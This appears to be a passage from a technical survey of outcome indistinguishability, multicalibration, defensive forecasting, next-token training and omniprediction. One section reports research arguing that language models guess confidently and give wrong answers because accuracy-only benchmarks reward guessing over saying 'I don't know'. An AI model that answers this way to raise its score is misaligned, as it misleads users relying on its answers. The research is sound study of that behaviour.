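The two lower levels are multiaccuracy and multicalibration in another form. To go from a group S to a test, take the test that outputs 1 if the case is in S and the outcome is 1. Its δ is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, so the formula for the advantage becomes

advantage = Pr[x is in S] × |average outcome in S − average prediction in S|

The second factor is the gap that multiaccuracy limits. For the language model that scored all its answers 0.7, the test "the question is about a capital city and the answer is right" outputs 1 on 45% of real cases (0.5 × 0.9) and 35% of simulated cases (0.5 × 0.7). The test's advantage is therefore 0.1, which equals the group's share (0.5) times its gap (0.2).

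In the other direction, every test defines two groups: the cases where it outputs 1 if the event happens, and the cases where it outputs 1 if the event does not happen. Its δ is membership of one group minus membership of the other. The advantage is therefore at most the sum of the two gaps, each weighted by group size, so it is at most ε if both gaps are at most ε/2. Checking whether a case is in either group takes one run of the test, so simple tests correspond to simple groups.

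For multicalibration, the test must also take the prediction as input. The test for a group S and a score v outputs 1 if the case is in S, its score is v and the outcome is 1. By the same calculation, its advantage is the gap in S at score v multiplied by the share of all cases that are in S with score v. Conversely, a test that takes the prediction as input defines two groups for each score level, and multicalibration on all those groups limits the test's advantage.

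A single test can have an advantage equal to a group's whole weighted calibration error. At score levels where the predictions are too low, it outputs 1 if the event happens, and at levels where they are too high, it outputs 1 if the event does not happen. The gaps at all levels then add up instead of cancelling. Writing this test requires knowing the direction of the gap at every level, and having to guess these directions is also what makes auditing for multicalibration hard.

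Guaranteeing multicalibration through OI requires a much smaller tolerance for OI, because the original definition of multicalibration requires small gaps even in small groups. Suppose every group contains at least a share γ of the cases and scores lie on a grid with m levels. To guarantee gaps of at most α, except at levels with too few cases, Dwork and colleagues require an OI tolerance ε of α²γ/m. With α and γ at 0.1 and ten levels, that is 0.0001. Going from multicalibration to OI loosens the tolerance by only a factor of four.

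### Why the definition compares outcomes and not predictions

An alternative that might seem more natural is to require the predictions themselves to look like Nature's probabilities, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability. The test receives a case, its real outcome and a probability, and must determine whether the probability is Nature's p*(x) or the predictor's p(x).

This requirement is too strong, because a single very simple test can reject every predictor that is not close to the truth. The test outputs 0 with probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the stated probability, and otherwise outputs 1. Suppose Nature is deterministic, so that p* is always 0 or 1 and always equals the outcome. When the test receives Nature's probabilities, the distance is zero and it always outputs 1. When it receives the predictor's, it outputs 0 at a rate equal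 to the average distance between p and p*. That average distance is the test's advantage, so a predictor passes only if p is close to p* on average. The test has an advantage of 1/2 against a predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone, even in the population where no feasible predictor could do better. If Nature's zeros and ones follow no pattern, a predictor can pass only if it has already seen the outcomes of nearly all cases.

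Nobody could run such a test anyway, because it needs Nature's probabilities as an input. Outcome indistinguishability uses only observed outcomes and outcomes that anyone with the predictor can simulate.

Dwork and colleagues show that the two definitions are equivalent, up to a factor of three in ε, for tests that give nearly the same result whenever the outcomes really come from the stated probabilities. An ordinary calibration check is one such test, since any Nature would pass it on its own probabilities, whatever they are, if the sample is large. The equivalence holds because the predictor's simulated outcomes paired with its own predictions, and Nature's outcomes paired with Nature's probabilities, both produce nearly the same result, so it makes little difference which pair serves as the comparison.

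Forecasting researchers have mostly studied tests that every Nature would pass, but a distinguisher can be a test that some Natures would fail. For example, it might estimate the survival rates in two groups of patients and output 0 more often the further apart the rates are. If the true rates differ widely, it will often output 0 on Nature's outcomes, and an indistinguishable predictor must reproduce that difference.

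### How large the predictor has to be

Dwork and colleagues build OI predictors at all four levels with one procedure, which generalises the patching algorithm for multicalibration. It starts by predicting 1/2 for every case. If some test has an advantage above ε, the procedure adds a multiple of that test's δ to the predictions and clips them to between 0 and 1. It repeats this until no test has an advantage above ε. Adding (advantage/2) × δ lowers the mean squared distance from p* by at least ¾ε². That distance is at most 1/4 at the start, since a prediction of 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so the procedure takes at most 1/(3ε²) rounds, or 33 for ε = 0.1.

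The procedure also works when tests can query the predictor, even though the tests then depend on a predictor that is still being built. In each round, the tests query the current version. If no test succeeds against that version, the procedure stops. If one does, the same calculation shows that the update brings the predictions closer to p*.

The number of rounds depends only on ε, but each round makes the predictor larger. If one test uses s logic gates, each round at the two lower levels adds at most 3s gates, which covers the two copies of the test needed to compute δ and a little arithmetic. After 33 rounds, the predictor is at most about 100 times as large as a single test.

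When a test can make up to q queries to the previous predictor, each copy of the test needs up to q copies of that predictor, because the queries concern different patients. The new predictor contains two copies of the test and needs one more copy of the old predictor to compute the prediction it corrects, so it contains up to 2q + 1 copies of the old one. With ten queries, the size multiplies by 21 in every round, which is a factor of about 10^43 after 33 rounds. The procedure may stop much earlier, but the proof allows for this size.

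Access to the code can make the predictor's size grow even faster. If tests may grow as a polynomial in the length of the code they read, a larger predictor allows larger tests, and correcting for these makes the next predictor larger again, so each round raises the size to a fixed power. Access alone doesn't cause this growth, since a predictor of size about s/ε⁴ is enough if the tests' size grows only with the square root of the code's length. The required size rises steeply once tests are large enough to run the predictor.

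| Level | What the board has besides files and outcomes | Equivalent condition on groups | Size that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy | order of s/ε² |
| Sample access | The prediction for each file | Multicalibration | order of s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Up to q queries on any patients | None known | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access, polynomial tests | The program's code | None known | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

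None of these sizes depends on how complicated Nature is, so a predictor of the stated size passes the tests even if survival follows an enormously complex law. Whatever access the tests have, the procedure needs about log(number of tests)/ε⁴ cases, ignoring smaller factors, when it uses fresh cases in every round. Answering the tests' queries increases the predictor's size and running time.

### How quick tests can force slow computations

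An extremely large predictor would be unusable, so it matters whether a better procedure could avoid the growth in size. Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that some of it is unavoidable. In most earlier work on indistinguishability, an object that fools simple tests need only be moderately more complex than the tests. Dwork and colleagues construct a Nature for which a moderately more complex predictor is not enough.

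The construction divides the cases into m parts of equal weight. In each part the outcome is the value of a function, and the functions get harder to compute from one part to the next. A simple test can check the predictor on the first part by computing the easiest function itself. The next function is too hard for a test to compute from scratch, but a test can compute it using values of the easier function, which it gets by querying the predictor. A predictor that is right on the first part must therefore also be right on the second to pass, and its answers there let another test check the third, and so on. To pass every test, the predictor must compute the last function, which takes very long to compute even though each test is quick.

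Counting cliques provides suitable functions. In a network of n people, a k-clique is a set of k people who all know each other. One way to count the k-cliques is to take each person in turn, count the (k − 1)-cliques among that person's acquaintances, and add up the results. This counts each k-clique once for each of its members, so dividing the total by k gives the number of k-cliques. For example, in a group of four people who all know each other, each person has three acquaintances, who form three pairs. The total is 12, and dividing by 3 gives four triangles, or 3-cliques. A test that can look up the smaller counts therefore needs only n of them, whereas trying every set of k people takes about n^k steps.

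An outcome has to be 0 or 1, but a count can be larger. The construction therefore adds a random selection of binary digit positions to each case and makes the outcome 1 if the count has an odd number of ones in those positions. A test can recover the full count by querying the predictor about several selections.

The other complication is more serious, because indistinguishability only forces the predictor to be right in most cases, and a test may need to look up the networks it gets wrong. A 2018 result by Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum solves this by replacing a question about one network with a modest number of questions about random networks. If most of the answers are right, they determine the original count. A predictor that is right on 94% of one part then lets the next test compute its function correctly at least 99% of the time on every input. With ε = 1/(100m), a predictor that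 passes that test must be right on at least 94% of the next part, so errors do not build up along the chain. The factor m appears in ε because each part contains only 1/m of the cases, so a 1% advantage within a part is only 1/(100m) overall.

Each test runs in about n³ steps however many parts there are. The predictor needs about as long as it takes to count m-cliques, so for this Nature, passing the tests is almost as hard as computing the outcomes. If counting k-cliques takes time n^(αk) for some fixed α > 0, the exponent in the predictor's running time is proportional to m, and therefore to 1/ε. Under this assumption, no predictor can run in time bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε. The construction in the previous section has a larger exponent, of order 1/ε².

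A companion result relies on a milder assumption, that BPP differs from PSPACE. BPP contains the problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Few researchers expect the two to be equal. Like clique counting, a known PSPACE problem has harder instances that reduce to easier ones and worst-case instances that reduce to random ones. The same chain of tests then shows that no polynomial-time predictor passes. The example is less realistic than the clique one, because Nature's outcomes take exponential time to compute. The hardness also applies only when ε shrinks as the cases get longer, whereas the clique result holds for a constant ε.

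### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clique result has lost its best-known support, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Dwork and colleagues could cite in 2020. ETH was the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, where 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Earlier work had shown that finding k-cliques in time n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k, would refute ETH. Counting them that fast would refute #ETH, the corresponding hypothesis about counting 3-SAT solutions.

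In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with its own. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n/√log n) times a polynomial. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

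The new algorithm also counts solutions, so it refutes #ETH as well as ETH. ETH could have failed without #ETH failing, since finding a solution can be easier than counting all of them. Both arguments from 3-SAT to the hardness of cliques now start from a false premise.

This does not make clique counting easy. A fast clique algorithm would yield a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but the reverse is not known to hold. Fortnow notes more generally that the consequences once drawn from ETH may still be true. The theorem about predictors also still holds, because its premise is that clique counting is hard, not that ETH is true. But ETH no longer gives a reason to believe that premise, which is now a separate conjecture.

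Other, weaker evidence remains. Lin, Ren and colleagues state in *Improved Hardness of Approximating k-Clique under ETH* (2023) that no algorithm finds k-cliques in time f(k) × n^c, with the same exponent c for every k, unless two classes of problems called W[1] and FPT are equal. If the classes differ, the exponent must grow with k, but it might grow only like log k, which would make the lower bound on predictors much smaller. ETH used to be a reason to believe that the classes differ, because it implied that the clique problem lies outside FPT, as Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum note in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*. Dwork and colleagues also cite a conjecture about the Set Cover problem, under which the exponent would have to grow at least in proportion to k/log k. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not obviously lead to one for Set Cover. If the conjecture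 holds for randomised algorithms, nearly the whole lower bound still holds, because any lower bound on the time for clique counting carries over to the predictor with only a small loss.

The result based on BPP and PSPACE does not depend on ETH. If the two classes were equal, every problem in NP, including 3-SAT, would have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm. The new algorithm is far from showing this. Computational Complexity points out that it gives nothing new even for NP problems such as Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

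### What auditors gain and what they cannot rule out

Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk scores, which courts in the United States often use, should at least be able to query the algorithm and not just examine its past predictions. With the same computing power, an auditor who can make queries can run much stronger tests.

The refutation of ETH barely weakens this argument. The lower bounds concern how much computation a predictor needs to pass every query-based test, whereas the auditor only needs some bad predictors to be detectable by queries. The example of the parents and children already provides one, without any unproved assumption. For long enough files, almost every possible rule for the adults' outcomes is too complicated for a program of the board's size to even approximate, yet one query per child reveals the fault. The program in that example has to be much larger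 than anything the board could run, as is the case in many audits.

Auditors can use the lunchtime result to decide what kind of access to request. A company might offer to run a fixed set of cases through its algorithm and hand over a short summary before the audit begins. A larger collection of tests on past predictions could supply everything that such a summary adds. To catch the program in the example, the board must be able to look at a child's file and then query the program about that child's parent.

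More troublingly, passing an audit does not prove that a predictor is close to Nature. The forecast of 1/2 for everyone passed despite being wrong about every patient. One can build a predictor that withstands very powerful tests, even by people who have its code, which is good news for anyone who wants a usable model. But Dwork and colleagues also describe this as the ability to learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. They conclude that trying to recover Nature's true laws from observations alone is futile, since a simple random model may pass all the same tests as a complicated deterministic law.

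Trying to refute such a predictor is futile only with the tests and information available at the time. A patient's genome may identify the patient uniquely and still, as Dwork and colleagues note, lack the information that determines whether that person will repay a loan. An auditor who has only the genome might then find no fault with a poor predictor, even with unlimited computing power. Collecting one more fact about each person could reveal the fault. The construction can then continue from the existing predictor, with the new fact added to every case and new tests that use it. Each correction still moves the predictions closer to Nature's by at least a minimum amount, so only a limited number of such discoveries can require substantial changes.

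## Numbers, sequences and text as outcomes

Survival and repayment are yes-or-no outcomes, so a single probability gives the full distribution of each. A forecast of rainfall in millimetres, or of the next word in a text, can be right in one respect and wrong in another. For example, an average of 10 mm of rain fits both a day that is certain to bring 10 mm and a day with an even chance of 20 mm or none. Extending outcome indistinguishability (OI) to such outcomes requires deciding how much of the distribution a predictor must state and how much a test may examine.

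### Full distributions and summaries

*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines several versions of outcome indistinguishability. The most demanding one requires the predictor to give a complete probability distribution over outcomes for every case. A test receives the case, the distribution and an outcome that is either real or drawn from that distribution.

One shortcut is to assume that outcomes follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, and predict only its mean and variance. This fails if Nature's outcomes follow a different distribution. A bell curve almost never produces a value of exactly zero, so the test "no rain at all" would distinguish its outcomes from Nature's in any place with dry days.

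Another option is to predict only summaries, such as the mean, and leave the rest of the distribution open. Someone must then fill in the rest before simulating outcomes, and it matters whether a single completed distribution must pass every test or each test can use a different one. Suppose the real outcome is never above 1/2 and is at most 1/4 half of the time, but the predictor gives a mean of 1/2. That mean is wrong, because the true mean is at most 3/8. Neither the test "at most 1/2" nor the test "at most 1/4" reveals the error on its own, because an outcome that always equals 1/2 passes the first, a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 passes the second, and both have a mean of 1/2. The two tests together do reveal it, because no single distribution with a mean of 1/2 passes both.

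The weakest version avoids this issue by allowing only tests whose results depend solely on the predicted summaries, so every way of filling in the rest of the distribution gives the same result. For these tests, Dwork and colleagues prove that OI is equivalent to multicalibration of the summaries, provided the summaries average properly over groups.

A group's mean is the average of its members' means, but its variance is generally not the average of their variances. If one patient is certain to stay in hospital for 2 days and another for 10, each stay has a variance of 0, yet the two stays together have a variance of 16. Since each patient stays only once, the data look the same as if both patients had faced an even chance of 2 or 10 days. Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor can assign everyone a variance of 0 and still pass tests that ignore the predicted mean. The remedy is to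 check variances only among cases with the same predicted mean, as Jung and colleagues had already done in 2021.

### What many possible outcomes cost

Multicalibration compares forecasts with outcome frequencies at each forecast level. With ten outcomes, a forecast is a list of ten probabilities, and each different list is a separate level. If probabilities are rounded to multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. With ten outcomes, most levels would contain too few cases to estimate the frequencies.

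*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) gives an analysis in which the amount of data needed for full multicalibration grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. The growth is polynomial if the checks can depend on the forecast only through simple polynomials. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes the same exponential dependence in a general theorem about many-valued outcomes.

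Fixing a list of tests and repairing only what they detect takes less computation. Dwork and colleagues start from a uniform distribution over N outcomes. When a test has an advantage above ε, they take each case and raise or lower the probabilities of the outcomes on which that test outputs 1 by a small factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Each repair reduces the average KL divergence from Nature, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, by at least ε²/4. The divergence starts at no more than ln N, so there are at most 4 ln(N)/ε² repairs. For ε = 0.1, this is 277 repairs with two outcomes and about 4,300 with a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

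The amount of data needed also grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of possible outcomes, but the running time grows with N itself because rescaling involves every outcome. That is manageable for a single word. There are about 10^94 possible 20-word passages, so predicting one would need only about 20 times as much data as predicting a single word, but an impossible amount of computing.

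### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced a different approach in 2005 in *Defensive forecasting*. The tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes it as making predictions by correcting past mistakes rather than by foreseeing the future.

Suppose the only test is whether the average forecast matches the frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total G of all past errors, where each error is the outcome minus the forecast. If G is positive, past forecasts were too low, so the forecaster announces 100%. If G is negative, the forecaster announces 0%. The new error then never has the same sign as G, which means that

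(G + new error)² ≤ G² + (new error)² ≤ G² + 1

After T days, G² is at most T, so the average error is at most 1/√T, whatever the weather. After 10,000 days, it is at most 0.01.

This forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather, and its forecasts can be very bad. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, and the first forecast is 50%. G is then 0.5, so the forecaster announces 100% for the second day, which is dry. G falls to −0.5, so the forecast for the third day is 0%, but it rains. The pattern repeats, so the forecaster is wrong every day after the first and still passes the test.

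The forecaster can solve the problem by keeping a second running total for odd days only. On odd days the forecaster reacts to the sum of the two totals, and the same algebra keeps each total below √(2T). It rains on every odd day, so errors on those days cannot cancel, and the forecaster must announce 100% on all but about √(2T) of them.

### Defensive Generation

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, use this method to produce whole distributions. Each round has four steps:

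1. The forecaster sees a case x, which Nature may choose in any way.
2. The forecaster predicts a list of summaries p, such as means and products of pairs.
3. The forecaster finds a distribution μ that has those summaries and announces it.
4. Nature reveals the outcome y, and the forecaster updates the record of past errors.

With many summaries, finding a single forecast that counteracts all the past errors can be computationally intractable. The algorithm therefore draws its forecast at random from a set that counteracts them on average, which recent optimisation methods can find quickly. For a test f, the gap after T rounds is

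OIGap(f) = |Σ E[f(x, p, y)] − Σ E[f(x, p, ỹ)]|

where both sums run over the rounds and ỹ is an outcome drawn from μ. Dividing by T gives the test's average advantage. Farina and Perdomo prove that the gap is at most a constant times √T, so the average advantage shrinks like 1/√T, even if an adversary picks the data. No method can improve on this rate. If the outcomes really did come from the announced distributions, chance alone would produce a gap of about √T.

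The guarantee covers tests that compute a weighted sum of the chosen summaries of the outcome. The weights may depend on the case and the forecast, but they must come from a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Such a family can contain infinitely many functions, such as all linear functions or all polynomials up to some degree. The algorithm handles them all with a formula for the similarity between two cases, without listing them.

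Larger weights loosen the bound, so rich families can require many more rounds. In one example, the forecaster predicts students' exam scores and must match their average and several higher moments in every group that a small decision tree can pick out. With 100 yes-or-no attributes and trees of depth 3, the bound grows by a factor of 100³, or a million, and the forecaster needs 10^12 times as many rounds to offset that growth.

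In the rainfall example, the outcome is the amount of rain in each of the 50 US states on one day. The forecaster predicts the mean for each state and the average product for each pair of states, so its predictions can reflect that a storm in Massachusetts usually reaches Rhode Island too. The tests can check for linear relationships between errors in either kind of prediction and the season, earlier rainfall or any other input. If the inputs and the test's weights are both scaled to length 1, the average gap is at most 4√(3/T). This bound falls to 0.01 after 480,000 days, or about 1,300 years, though it covers the worst case, in which the weather is chosen to make the forecaster fail.

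A test outside the covered class can easily distinguish outcomes simulated from these forecasts from real ones. The construction for matching means and products puts all the probability on at most 101 national rainfall maps each day. A test that checks whether the day's map is one of them would output 1 on every simulated outcome and on almost no real one. Tests of whether three states flood together are also outside the class, because they need products of three amounts.

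In the language example, the outcome is the next token, a word or part of a word, and the case is all the text so far. A fixed neural network turns that text into a list of numbers, and each test gives every possible token a weight that is linear in those numbers. At unit scale, the average gap after T tokens is at most 4/√T, which is 0.01 after 160,000 tokens. The size of the vocabulary does not appear in the bound.

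These rates are much better than those for multicalibration. Reaching an average gap of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, whereas *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives about 1/ε³ cases for multicalibration, even with yes-or-no outcomes. Farina and Perdomo note that the number of rounds must grow like the number of possible outcomes raised to a power of 1/ε if errors have to be small when added up over every separate forecast level. The rates are better because the tests are milder. None of the families in their examples contains a test that reacts only to one exact forecast.

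### Next-token training and longer passages

In the language example, the forecaster sees the true token after every prediction. But a language model that writes a passage continues from its own output, so small errors could accumulate. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether training a model to predict one token at a time still produces good passages.

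Each test receives the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. A test's advantage is an average over all positions in the document. The test is not given the model's probabilities, so this is no-access OI, the weakest level.

The models are recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. Training minimises the next-token loss, the average of −log(probability given to the token that actually came next). The procedure trains a network of a randomly chosen size and then a slightly larger one. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k, the procedure keeps the smaller network. Otherwise it moves up a size and compares again. With probability at least 0.9, it tries only two sizes, and no test of bounded size and running time then has an advantage above ε.

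The proof uses a successful test to build a better model. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on the model's passages than on real ones, with advantage α. Making the passages on which it outputs 1 slightly less likely lowers the loss by at least α²/4k. The bound includes k because passages that start at neighbouring positions overlap, so the correction can apply only to every k-th starting point. Cao and Vempala show that a slightly larger network can make this correction. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by ε²/4k, no test has an advantage above ε. Training only has to minimise the loss, so nobody needs to know or run the tests.

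The loss starts at a fixed value and cannot go below zero, so only a limited number of sizes can be followed by a drop that large. A starting size chosen at random from a range with ten times that many sizes avoids them with probability at least 0.9.

The resulting network has a size of order k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test. This size does not depend on the length of the documents. The bound on the network's running time is the test's running time multiplied by (k2^k)^O(k/ε²), because each correction goes through all possible passages of k tokens. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, with the hidden constant set to 1, this factor is about 10^4010.

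Some slowness is probably unavoidable. For example, if the training text consists of large numbers followed by their prime factors, a small test can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is believed to be intractable.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution of documents. Real training uses a finite sample, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much data is needed. The search method may also stop short of the minimum, and most current language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. The result is good evidence that next-token loss is a sensible target for producing coherent passages, but it doesn't guarantee that any existing model produces them.

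### Why matching the text produces errors

A model that passes these tests matches its training text, including the false parts. Suppose 5% of passages in the training text contain a myth that a small network can recognise. With ε = 0.01, a model passes only if between 4% and 6% of its passages contain the myth, so a model that never repeats it fails.

Clean training text would not be enough to prevent errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model fitted to a finite amount of error-free text will still produce plausible falsehoods, often called hallucinations. They relate writing to a simpler yes-or-no task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. Half of the examples in the task are training texts and half are random members of E, and a classifier has to tell them apart.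 Any language model can serve as this classifier, by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model's generated texts are wrong, and δ is the difference between how often training texts exceed the threshold and how often generated texts do.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model generates errors. If it accepts many wrong texts, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them often. If it rejects many valid training texts and δ is small, the model must also generate rejected texts often. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a small total probability, at most |V|/|E|, and the other rejected texts it generates must be errors.

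The quantity δ is the distinguishing advantage of a simple test that checks whether the model gives a text a high probability. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fails this test if the training text usually contains answers. Minimising next-token loss tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, scaling the high probabilities up or down would lower the loss. The theorem therefore implies that a model which resembles its training text in this respect must make errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart.

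Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern helps to predict them. For such facts, the error rate after initial training is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. That share estimates how often a new question will concern a fact absent from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If the share is 20% with a billion training examples, the full bound gives an error rate of at least 19% minus δ. Facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday, do not count toward the share.

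This is consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem. A small network can store a thousand birthdays and check a model's answers against them, so a model that passed all small tests would have to get most of those birthdays right if they came up often enough to matter. But that model minimises its loss over the whole distribution, which includes every birthday. A model trained on a finite sample cannot learn birthdays missing from the sample.

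### Why the errors persist

The bound applies to models that have had only their initial training, and later training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist because of the way developers grade models. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

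Their later paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The researchers also had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy.

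The argument about grading is less well supported than the theorem, because these results show only that a developer who cares about accuracy scores has a reason to reject a useful safeguard. They do not measure how much such scores influence what developers do, or how much less often models would hallucinate if the scoring changed.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini under stated rules of this kind. An evaluator can vary t and check whether a model abstains at the right times, without asking it for a numerical confidence score.

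## Omniprediction: one forecast for many decisions

Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1 whatever the weather. Getting wet is a loss of 5 for Ana, who is wearing a suit, and 2 for Ben, who is wearing an old coat. Without an umbrella, Ana loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, so she should carry one. Ben loses only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so he should leave it at home. In general, carrying is better when the chance of rain exceeds the loss from carrying divided by the loss from getting wet. This threshold is 20% for Ana and 50% for Ben. Both can decide correctly from the probability, but a service that announced only "take an umbrella" would mislead Ben.

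Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, use the same payoffs for a hospital that can pay to expand its capacity before a possible surge in COVID-19 cases. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, mention language model users who must decide whether to trust an answer or seek help. If checking an answer carries a loss of 1 and relying on a wrong one carries a loss of 5, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%.

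### The definition

Developers usually choose a loss function and then train a model to minimise it. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) point out that developers often cannot know the right loss before training. A prediction of whether someone has an infectious disease might inform a decision about going for a walk or about working in a nursing home, and future treatments may carry risks that nobody can foresee.

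A model trained for one user may also lose information that another user needs. In an example adapted from the same paper, each day has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the chance of rain is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Ben should carry an umbrella when x₁ is greater than x₂, so he needs only the score x₁ − x₂. That score is −0.5 both on a day with measurements 0.1 and 0.6 and on a day with measurements 0.5 and 1, but the chance of rain is 14% on the first day and 33% on the second. Ana should carry an umbrella only on the second day, and she cannot distinguish the two days using Ben's score.

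An omnipredictor avoids this problem for a stated class of losses and a stated class of rival rules. A loss ℓ(y, a) is what a user loses by taking decision a when the outcome is y. A rival c goes straight from a case to a decision, as in "carry an umbrella if the morning is cloudy". The user of a forecast v takes the decision k(v) that would be best if v were the true chance, which is the a that minimises v × ℓ(1, a) + (1 − v) × ℓ(0, a). The predictor p is an omnipredictor with tolerance ε if, for every loss ℓ and every rival c in the two classes,

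E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε

The developer fixes p before anyone chooses a loss, and computing k requires no data. The comparison is demanding because it uses the best competitor for each loss, even if finding that competitor would require separate training.

Nature's probabilities p* satisfy the definition for all losses and all rivals. If the rivals included every possible rule, few other predictions would satisfy it. Gibbs and Tibshirani consider the most that any user with a bounded loss could gain by switching from p to p*. If D is the average distance between p and p*, this gain is at most 2D and at least D²/210, so competing with every rule amounts to learning p*. With ten features, and no assumption about p* except that it changes at a limited rate, the error in estimating p* can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/12) with n cases. At that rate, halving the error takes about 4,000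 times as much data, but the goal becomes achievable when the rivals are restricted.

### From indistinguishability to good decisions

The first proof that omnipredictors can be learned went through multicalibration and did not use simulated outcomes. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct argument. It starts from the fact that if outcomes really came from the forecasts, the forecasts would be the true probabilities, and acting on them would be optimal. Three inequalities carry this over to real outcomes:

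1. Real loss of the forecast-based decision ≤ its simulated loss + ε
2. Simulated loss of the forecast-based decision ≤ simulated loss of the rival
3. Simulated loss of the rival ≤ its real loss + ε

Together, the three inequalities show that the forecast-based decision is worse than the rival by at most 2ε. The second inequality holds for any predictor, because k picks the best decision for outcomes drawn from the forecast. The first and third are cases of outcome indistinguishability (OI) in which the test outputs the user's loss. The paper calls the first one "decision OI" and the third one "hypothesis OI". Decision OI and hypothesis OI together imply "loss OI", meaning the difference between the rival's loss and the user's loss is nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes.

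For any decision rule, the gap between real and simulated loss is the size of

E[(y − p(x)) × (ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a))]

where a is the decision the rule makes in case x. For Ana, the second factor is 0 when she carries an umbrella, since that costs 1 in any weather, and 5 when she does not. The first inequality therefore depends only on days with a forecast below 20%, when she leaves the umbrella at home. It holds if the average forecast on those days is close to the frequency of rain, which calibration guarantees. The third inequality depends only on the days when the rival rule leaves the umbrella at home. Those days form a group, and multiaccuracy on that group is enough.

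A forecaster needs both properties. Suppose 40 of 100 mornings are cloudy, and it rains on 24 of those days and on 6 of the 60 days with clear mornings. A constant forecast of 30% is calibrated. Given this forecast, Ana always carries her umbrella, and her loss is 1 per day. Her average loss would be 0.7 if she carried it only on cloudy mornings. On outcomes simulated from the constant forecast, that rule has an average loss of 1.3, so the third inequality fails. Forecasting 60% on cloudy mornings and 10% on clear ones fixes this, and lowers Ana's loss to 0.7 and Ben's from 0.6 to 0.52.

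The predictor that predicted the last of a row of coin flips from the first has the opposite fault, since it is multiaccurate but not calibrated. If rain depended on the last flip, Ana would trust its confident forecasts and lose 1.75 per day on average, compared with 1 if she always carried an umbrella.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

The tests for multicalibration combine the forecast with the rival's decision, but neither inequality needs such a test. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker condition, calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires a predictor to be calibrated over all cases and multiaccurate on the groups.

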